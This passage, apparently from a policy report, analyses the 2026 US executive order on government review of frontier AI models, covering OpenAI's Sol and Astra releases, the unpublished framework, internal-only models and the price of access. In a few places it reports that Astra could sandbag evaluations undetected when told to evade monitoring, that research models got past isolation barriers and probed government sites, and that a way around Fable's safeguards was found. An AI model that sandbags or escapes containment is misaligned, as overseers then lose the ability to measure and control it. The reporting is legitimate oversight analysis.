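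A May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. The order creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if a review took longer than 30 days. In theory, the developer could release the model anyway, because the process is voluntary.

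### A secret threshold in a single field

California's SB 53 sets a public compute threshold, so a developer can work out before training whether the law will cover its model. Under the federal order, the developer has to ask officials, because the benchmark and the threshold are both classified. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The federal category also covers only one kind of danger, hacking. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, even though it could pose one of the catastrophic risks named in California's law. A specialised hacking program might qualify even if it could do nothing else. The order does not require covered models to be general-purpose or among the leading models, although the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, applies the "match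 or exceed" definition to them.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly and escape designation. Hostile governments could also learn from the questions which kinds of attack worry American officials most. But if the threshold is secret too, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies it equally to every company.

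The choice of agency is also unusual. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order gives an intelligence agency the lead role in evaluating commercial AI. The NSA has expertise that few civilian agencies can match, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes want to exploit a flaw that a new model finds instead of having it fixed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's thirteen-day preview

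OpenAI said within days that it would comply with the order (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 5 June 2026). But GPT-5.6 was ready before the agencies had finished the framework, so OpenAI and the government had to improvise.

On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol, the flagship model, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had shown US officials its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and the officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI limited all three models to these partners, who could use them through the API and Codex, its programming tool, but not yet in ChatGPT.

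OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days earlier. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that there were roughly 20 approved customers and that OpenAI had not named any of them.

In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making "this kind of government access process" the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from customers, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. The company accepted the restriction as a short-term step towards a wider release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

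OpenAI also had safety reasons for a gradual start. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

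Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. It wanted to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards also interrupted legitimate work, but Altman's post suggests that OpenAI would have launched publicly if the government had not intervened.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. The models became generally available the next day in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and the programming service GitHub Copilot. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users needed at least a Plus subscription to use Sol.

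### Who approves the partners

In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity users, and it exercised this control through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

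OpenAI said only that it had "shared" its partners' participation in the June preview with the government, which could mean that it told officials or asked their permission. An article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), reported that officials had to approve access case by case.

The government's power over Anthropic's partners is better documented. The evidence includes Lutnick's list of approved Mythos 5 users in June and the joint review of top-tier applicants since October. But the claim that the government controls both companies' lists depends on anonymous sources.

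The joint selection described in the order might not feel very different to an applicant, because if the developer and the government must both agree on a partner, either can reject the applicant.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

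The White House decided not to publish the framework, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process. The official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| | Executive order, June | Framework, as reported in August |
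|---|---|---|
| Models covered | those above a classified level of cyber ability | closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | not mentioned | excluded |
| Officials in charge | the NSA's director sets the threshold | officials from several parts of the administration review models |
| Government access | up to 30 days, with security and confidentiality rules | up to 30 days, with secure storage, restricted staff access and detailed logs |
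| Trusted partners | chosen jointly but not defined | still unclear |

The reported definition is broader than the order's in that "national security risks" could include biological weapons as well as hacking. But the framework leaves out every model whose weights the public can download, which makes it narrower in that respect. Axios' sources also said that the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". A developer could therefore be unable to tell from the document whether its next model was covered.

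Leaving out open-weight models gives companies an incentive to avoid the review by publishing their weights, which nobody can reverse. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the review to open models, although advisers had told companies at the meeting that they would not test such models for now.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to what customers will receive, but leaves little time to retrain it if the tests reveal a serious problem. It is unclear who could settle a disagreement about the results. Reportedly, the White House had not put any one official or department in charge, and the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together.

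Supporters of the secrecy cite national security and the need to keep revising the framework as the technology changes. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, argued in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that a rulebook meant to protect the public could not work if only technology companies knew its contents.

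Secrecy could also make the programme less effective. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Officials probably also know the least about those companies' models.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right called in September for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters especially to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models. When Axios asked in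 August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, Axios, 2026).

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for dangerous cyber ability. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

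GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach this level. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Astra reaching it, and the company increased its testing of safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach this level.

The Critical rating describes what Astra can do with suitable tools and access, which is more than an ordinary customer can get it to do. OpenAI's case for selling Astra therefore depends on safeguards. OpenAI made Astra more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol and trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as possibly high-risk. When customers have Astra use tools, OpenAI also monitors it for harmful actions it takes on its own.

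Outside testers found Astra to be a large improvement over Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security company Irregular, compares the two models on several tests, including FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
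| FrontierCyber, elite | none solved | none solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. But Astra's lead is large at every level below elite. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra, with its safeguards off, could take over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

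OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak. Axios reported that ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers and API developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI also planned to offer it through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The delay was meant to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A few days is a much shorter head start than the nine weeks that Glasswing's partners had.

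The limits on what Astra would do were meant to last longer than the limits on who could use it. At launch, the model would do defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but it would not create exploits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that trusted Daybreak users could eventually do more complex work with it. Anthropic had made a similar division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

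Limited capacity, as well as security, gives OpenAI a reason to start with a small group. In June, the company said that a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, running on chips made by Cerebras, would go to selected customers while it expanded capacity. A shortage of chips may also have made a gradual start attractive for a model as large as Astra.

The government's role in Astra's release is less clear. OpenAI had promised in June to let officials review its models, and by September the framework had been complete for a month. OpenAI's safety overview describes only the company's own precautions and findings. It doesn't mention how long officials had the model, whether they asked for changes, or whether the NSA designated it as covered.

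OpenAI found that when its testers told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that called for it, and OpenAI also found that Astra respected security limits better than Sol overall. But a government threshold based on a benchmark, such as the NSA's, works only if scores reflect what models can do, so reviewers need ways to check that a low score is genuine.

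### The autumn commitments

On 30 September the White House announced another voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after a meeting with Trump. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, accept independent assessments and have a board-level committee review reports on their internal controls. The administration announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

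The commitments add outside audits, which aren't in the June order. But they don't resolve the main uncertainties about the framework, which are who qualifies as a trusted partner and what happens if a developer rejects an official request.

OpenAI had initially limited Sol and the first Astra to selected customers, but subscribers and API customers could use its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the day of its release in November. Officials may have examined it privately beforehand.

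### Is the process licensing in practice?

The order does not let officials require a company to get permission before selling a product, or punish it for selling without permission, as they could under an ordinary licensing system. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

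The Center for American Progress bases its case on what happened after the order. It argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the administration set the standards for models, decide who gets early access and determine when the public can use them. Its main evidence is that, in June and July, Commerce restricted Fable 5, OpenAI limited Sol at the government's request two weeks later, and the broad launch came only after the reported approval.

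Conner wrote both this article and the Lawfare one, so they are one critic's view, but people with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary" system of licensing or preapproval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's rules. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the order to Yicai as a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

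The best evidence for this view is the order against Fable 5, which came within hours after officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. OpenAI had good reason to consider this when it received its own request.

But OpenAI may have had other reasons to comply. It was helping to design a framework that would govern its future releases, and cooperating gave it influence. Just Security argues that the leading companies gain from such an arrangement because official approval makes them look responsible and can keep competitors out. If this is right, the companies are partly the government's partners, and calling the arrangement "licensing" overstates their reluctance. Altman's complaint about the preview suggests that OpenAI liked having a review process much more than it liked this particular restriction.

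The description fits Sol's launch well, because OpenAI wanted to release the model but waited, at the government's request, until officials agreed. It fits the launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less clearly, because there is no public evidence that officials delayed either one. Ropes & Gray warned in June that a wider system of "de facto compliance expectations" could develop. That may be happening, but one clear case is not enough to establish it.

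This informal process could be worse for a developer than formal licensing. Licensing laws usually set out what applicants must submit, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. A company that receives a private request from the White House has none of these protections, and the administration can truthfully say that the company agreed.

### Favouritism and the security case

An unpublished process makes it easier for officials to help their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while rejecting the Democratic National Committee. It also warns that a president could delay one company's model and approve a rival's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but the existing rules would not require the government to disclose or explain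 either decision.

Large companies also have an advantage because they can afford lawyers and a Washington office to deal with agencies, which start-ups usually can't. The three leading laboratories commented on the draft framework, while many smaller developers had to rely on news reports about it. Stan notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Just Security quotes advice from the law firm A&O Shearman that companies should approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

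The record so far does not show that the government favoured OpenAI over Anthropic. Customers waited 13 days for Sol after its preview began, and Fable was unavailable for 19 days. The difference is small, and the cases differ because Anthropic had already put Fable on sale and Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. But the administration's long dispute with Anthropic gives outsiders a reason to suspect bias. On the day Astra launched, the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, according to Semafor.

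The security argument for early review is still strong. Although a developer knows its model best, the government knows more about hostile intelligence services and the weaknesses of its own networks. In May, before the order, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before they reached the market.

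Irregular's results also show how quickly a new model can increase the danger. Astra appeared ten weeks after Sol's preview began and solved more than twice as many of the hard challenges as Sol. If a government studied each model only once it was on sale, it would be preparing for attacks that were already possible.

The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find flaws and distribute patches. But 30 days of early access is only a third of the usual period for preparing a fix. The rejected 90-day draft would have matched that period but kept the model from defenders outside government for two more months.

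The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to make such restrictions temporary, require the government to disclose them, and give companies access to the courts. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask for its evaluation standards. House members from both parties have proposed a FRONTIER Act. Trump opposes federal legislation, according to Duball.

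The administration could answer many of the objections without a new law. It could keep its benchmark questions secret and publish the rest, including the kinds of ability that bring a model under review, the deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners and the name of an official who can hear complaints. OpenAI does something similar with its Critical threshold, which it describes publicly without publishing every test for it.

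## Models used only inside the companies that built them

Governments and trusted partners usually see a model when its developer is preparing to release it. Developers also do research with models that no customer can use. In October 2026, two of those models solved the same famous problem in theoretical computer science. Outsiders learned what the models could do only because the companies chose to publish the results.

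### The October results on 3-SAT

On 16 October an internal Claude research model, with no human input, found the core of a new algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT. Anthropic published it on 27 October in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI had announced its own solution a day earlier and credited an internal AI system, as Popular AI reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026).

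A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, with three variables in each condition, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for this task needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithms need fewer steps than this once n is large enough.

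Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows no faster than a multiple of n × log log n ÷ √(log n), which is an ever smaller fraction of n as n increases. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, and those results have lost their support. But the algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

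Outsiders, then, lacked the ability to make such discoveries. The Claude model produced 14 million tokens of output while finding the core algorithm, which would cost $700 at Claude Fable 5's list price of $50 per million. That excludes any failed attempts, but a university could probably have afforded the same work if it had had the model. A public model might also have found the algorithm, and ruling that out would require testing public models on the same problem.

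Better evidence of a gap comes from earlier in the month. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. It adds that the AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given, which implies that it was given more than 3,700. Two weeks later, *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) described Claude as "maybe not as good at proving theorems as the unreleased OpenAI model", but better at writing proofs up. This is an informal opinion, but it comes from specialists outside both companies.

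Outsiders can check a model's results more easily in mathematics, because anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. Both companies also wrote their 3-SAT results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The companies' next joint disclosure contains much less for outsiders to examine. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider these weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist attack by quantum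 computers.

Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The secrecy is defensible, since publishing the method could help attackers before everyone else has switched. Testing for such flaws before release also gives defenders a head start, as it did with Mythos Preview. But until the switch is complete, a few people at two companies and in government know about flaws in systems that everyone uses. The companies are adding safeguards against cryptographic attacks to their internal models as well as their commercial ones, which suggests they recognise that private models need controls too.

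Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, gave an early warning about private use in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. It argued that a company could use its best models to speed up its own AI research, so that its models' abilities grew quickly without outsiders noticing. In the worst cases, the company could lose control of the models, or a few people could gain unchecked power. The autumn results support the premise that important abilities can exist in private, but they are not evidence that either worst case is under way.

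### Why companies hold models back

Safety work is the best-documented reason for keeping a model internal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, explained that GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards because of its Critical cyber rating. In July, the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described a model for long-running tasks that was given to a limited number of staff. OpenAI paused their access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, and restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. In this case internal use also served as safety testing, because the faults appeared only once employees gave the model real work.

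The companies also document their use of unreleased models for research. In August, Anthropic described how a research version of Claude had found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed, and it then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI also had an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that it did not plan to release.

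This shows that private models are useful for research, but it is only an inference that companies withhold models for that purpose. The inference is plausible because a chip serving customers cannot run an experiment at the same time, and some research uses far more computing power than an ordinary customer would. For example, 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

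Another inferred reason for keeping a model internal is the computing capacity needed to serve customers. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was straining its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company this short of capacity has an obvious motive to delay an even more demanding model. But OpenAI had already released Astra, so this does not show that it has ever held a model back to save capacity.

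The evidence for a competitive motive is weaker still. Keeping a model private gives its developer a research tool that rivals lack and stops them from querying the model to distil it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited neither advantage as a reason when they announced their autumn results. OpenAI has argued nearly the opposite, that a laboratory holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

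### How long the gap lasts

Companies rarely publish when their staff start using a model. GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that by 1 August OpenAI had used "an internal version of Astra" on ten mathematical problems. OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and to subscribers soon afterwards, so internal use began at least 33 days before the first release.

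For other models, one can use the earliest public evidence that they existed, such as a limited release or a dated proof. All dates in the table are from 2026.

| Model | In use by | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models of the Mythos class | 7 April | 9 June, as Fable 5 | at least 63 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July | at least 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August | soon after 3 September | at least 33 days |
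| OpenAI's mathematics model | 23 September | 17 November, if it became GPT-6.2 Astra | at least 55 days |
| Claude model that solved 3-SAT | 16 October | 9 November, if it became Fable 5.2 | at least 24 days |

The last two rows depend on guesses about which product, if any, each research model became. If neither model has been released, the gaps had reached 73 and 50 days by 5 December. The first row compares two models of similar ability, Mythos Preview and Fable 5, rather than two releases of one model.

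These figures show that gaps of one or two months occur, but the sample is too weak to calculate a typical gap. It covers five cases from two companies in a single year. Every figure is a minimum, because employees presumably had each model before the first public sign of it. Companies are also more likely to mention a private model when it has done something impressive, and the table cannot include models that they neither mention nor release. An "internal version" may differ from the product later released under the same name.

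Some evidence suggests that competition keeps the gap short. Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the same hypothesis at almost the same time, so neither could count on a long private lead over the other. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and a company seeking investors has good reason to sell its best model. Private models are also not always far ahead of those on sale. Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with an internal research model that it describes as "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1", which it has sold since 1 September.

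A short gap would also mean a fairly small difference in general ability. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 20 points over the past year. At that rate, a two-month gap would amount to about three points, the same as the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October.

Competition pushes companies to release products, but a research model doesn't have to become a product. A company can sell a very good model and keep a better one for itself. It can also release a model while withholding its most dangerous abilities, as both companies do in cybersecurity. An average score on a general index would not reveal a large private lead in one field, such as mathematics or code-breaking.

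### OpenAI's rules for staff use

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how the company controls models before release. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment with no internet connection. It relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not trust a model's training to prevent harm at this stage. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

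Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for ordinary work outside that environment, for example in a staff version of ChatGPT. 日本時事新聞 explains that the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk because the model's mistakes can now damage the systems the company runs on.

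Before giving staff access to a model, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. It also replays records of real programming work to see how the model would behave. Once staff have access, OpenAI monitors everything the model produces and applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

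OpenAI tightened its controls after research models got past barriers meant to isolate them. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent layers of network blocking. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Pausing sets a company back in a close race, so it is some evidence that OpenAI takes the risks of private models seriously.

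The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during the development of the most dangerous models, those that reach a Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI enforces all these rules itself, which is their weakness. An internal advisory group can examine decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but the company can rewrite the rules. It announced in August that it was doing so, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

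### What the law requires

California's SB 53 covers internal use but requires little public disclosure about it. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model only when it makes the model available to someone outside the company. The safety frameworks that large developers publish must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade human oversight. These developers must review their safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

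Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public cannot obtain these summaries through the state's public records law. SB 53 also protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a serious danger. This protection matters more for a model used only inside the company, because customers cannot discover its faults.

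OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model could get around oversight. Outsiders can't tell from this wording which internal models are covered. OpenAI (2026) also says that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements.

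The EU's AI Act depends more on whether a company puts a model on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only proves theorems for its developer's researchers would probably be exempt. If the developer intends to sell the model in Europe, the European Commission expects it to manage systemic risks during development too, including while the model is used only internally.

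This makes the developer's plans important, but outsiders cannot easily check them. A company could describe a model as a research tool for months and then decide to sell it. Neither law requires a public list of internal models, so citizens and customers do not know how many there are, when staff began using them or how much of a company's research they do. Regulators may know more, but the companies themselves write the summaries that California receives. The independent audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could help without making the models public, if the auditors can examine systems the company does not sell.

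## Who can use the strongest models: price, country, identity and approval

Even after a developer releases a model, customers have to pay, live in a country where the developer sells, and in some cases prove their identity or apply for approval. As of early December 2026, none of the three leading developers promises its best model to people on free plans, and most subscriptions limit how much customers can use it. A few vetted organisations can use capabilities that no subscription includes.

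### What five kinds of user can get

The table compares access for a free user, paying subscribers on two plan levels, a small company, a university researcher and the operator of a power grid or similar system. It assumes all are in countries where the three developers sell. Google's column lists only its ordinary plans.

| User | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on a free plan | Claude, but no Fable model | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini, which picks the model automatically |
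| Subscriber, standard plan | Fable 5.2, with credits only | GPT-6.2 Astra for projects, GPT-6 Sol for chat | Gemini 4 Neon |
| Subscriber, higher plan | Fable 5.2 for up to half of the weekly allowance | the same with higher caps, plus some GPT-6 Astra in chat | Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon |
| Small company outside the US | Fable 5.2 through premium seats, credits or the API | GPT-6.2 Astra through Business seats or the API | Gemini in Google Workspace, or the API |
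| University security researcher | Fable 5.2, with fewer blocks on security work after approval | GPT-6.2 Astra, with fewer limits on security work after approval | an ordinary Gemini plan |
| Vetted infrastructure operator | Mythos 5.2 for approved security work | cyber abilities reserved for Daybreak members | an ordinary business plan |

Anthropic has the strictest rules for individuals. According to its *Claude Fable models on your plan*, free accounts cannot use any Fable model, and Claude Pro subscribers pay for each use on top of their subscription. Google is less strict. According to its *Get more out of Gemini*, the $19.99 plan includes Gemini 4 Neon, which has the third-highest score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Gemini 4 Carbon comes with plans from $99.99, though $19.99 subscribers in some countries can use it in Google Search.

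OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra to Plus subscribers at $20 a month, but only in Codex and in Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer projects. Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's help pages, reports that the ordinary chat window kept its older models. Since October those have been GPT-6 Sol for most paying customers and the lighter GPT-6 Luna for people on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

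### Price and usage caps

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens through the API, as Rojas reported. Anthropic lists the same prices for Mythos 5.2. Anyone who can afford Astra could also afford Mythos, so price does not explain why Mythos is kept from the public.

Suppose an agent reviews a large program in 50 rounds, reading 40,000 tokens and writing 10,000 in each. That makes 2 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens. With either model, the job would cost:

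(2 × $8) + (0.5 × $40) = $36

A company that ran one such job every working day would pay about $9,000 a year. Anthropic's fast mode for Mythos 5.2 would double the price to $72 per job. The same job would cost $9 with GPT-6.2 Sol, which is priced at $2 and $10 per million tokens. Two models rarely use the same number of tokens for the same job, so its cost can differ even when their token prices are the same.

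OpenAI says Sol almost matches Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. A small company that cannot afford Astra might lose little if it mainly needs programming help, but more if it needs a model for the long research projects OpenAI recommends Astra for.

At API prices, a $20 subscription would pay for little more than half of the example job, which helps explain why developers cap subscribers' use. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates how many messages a Plus subscriber can send in five hours:

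| Model | Messages in five hours |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 to 45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 to 160 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350 to 3,000 |

The ranges are wide because a message can be a quick question or a request to rebuild a program. A weekly limit may also apply. These estimates are for GPT-6 Astra. Customers may be able to send more messages with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI says needs fewer output tokens for demanding tasks.

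ChatGPT Pro costs $100, $200 or $500 a month. It has no five-hour limit in Work and Codex and includes some use of GPT-6 Astra in the chat window. In September, Notebookcheck put the allowance at 50 messages a week on the $100 plan and 200 on the $200 plan. For small companies, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists 15 Astra messages a month on a Standard seat, the cheapest, and 50 a week on a Premium seat.

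Developers set these caps partly because they are short of chips. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, writes that Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions and sell it only at API prices because it was concerned about computing capacity. The temporary offer that began when Fable returned in July eventually ran until the 19th. Anthropic then made the model a permanent part of its Max plans, which Willison attributes to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol.

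Cheaper plans did not benefit. Pro subscribers received a one-time $100 credit, enough for at most two million output tokens at Fable 5's list price. Even Max subscribers' overall limits fell by a third on the same day, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

### Over a billion users, but of which model?

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Most of them probably do not use its strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, because the free plan does not include it and paying customers have to open Work or Codex to find it.

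OpenAI's revenue gives a rough upper limit on how many people pay it at least $20 a month. In late August the company was taking in a little over $40 billion a year. If all of that had come from $20 monthly subscriptions, it would have had about 170 million subscribers, or one in seven weekly users. The real share must be smaller, because OpenAI also earns money from API customers, large companies and more expensive plans. The estimate leaves out people who pay less, but the cheaper Go plan comes with Luna in the chat window anyway.

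OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced unlimited text chats for free users in August, with a button for harder questions. Free users can also try Codex and Work, with limited use of both, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). But for finding a fault in a large program, unlimited chats with a light model are no substitute for a few hours with a strong one. The number of weekly users is therefore a poor measure of how many people could do such work.

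### Country and ownership

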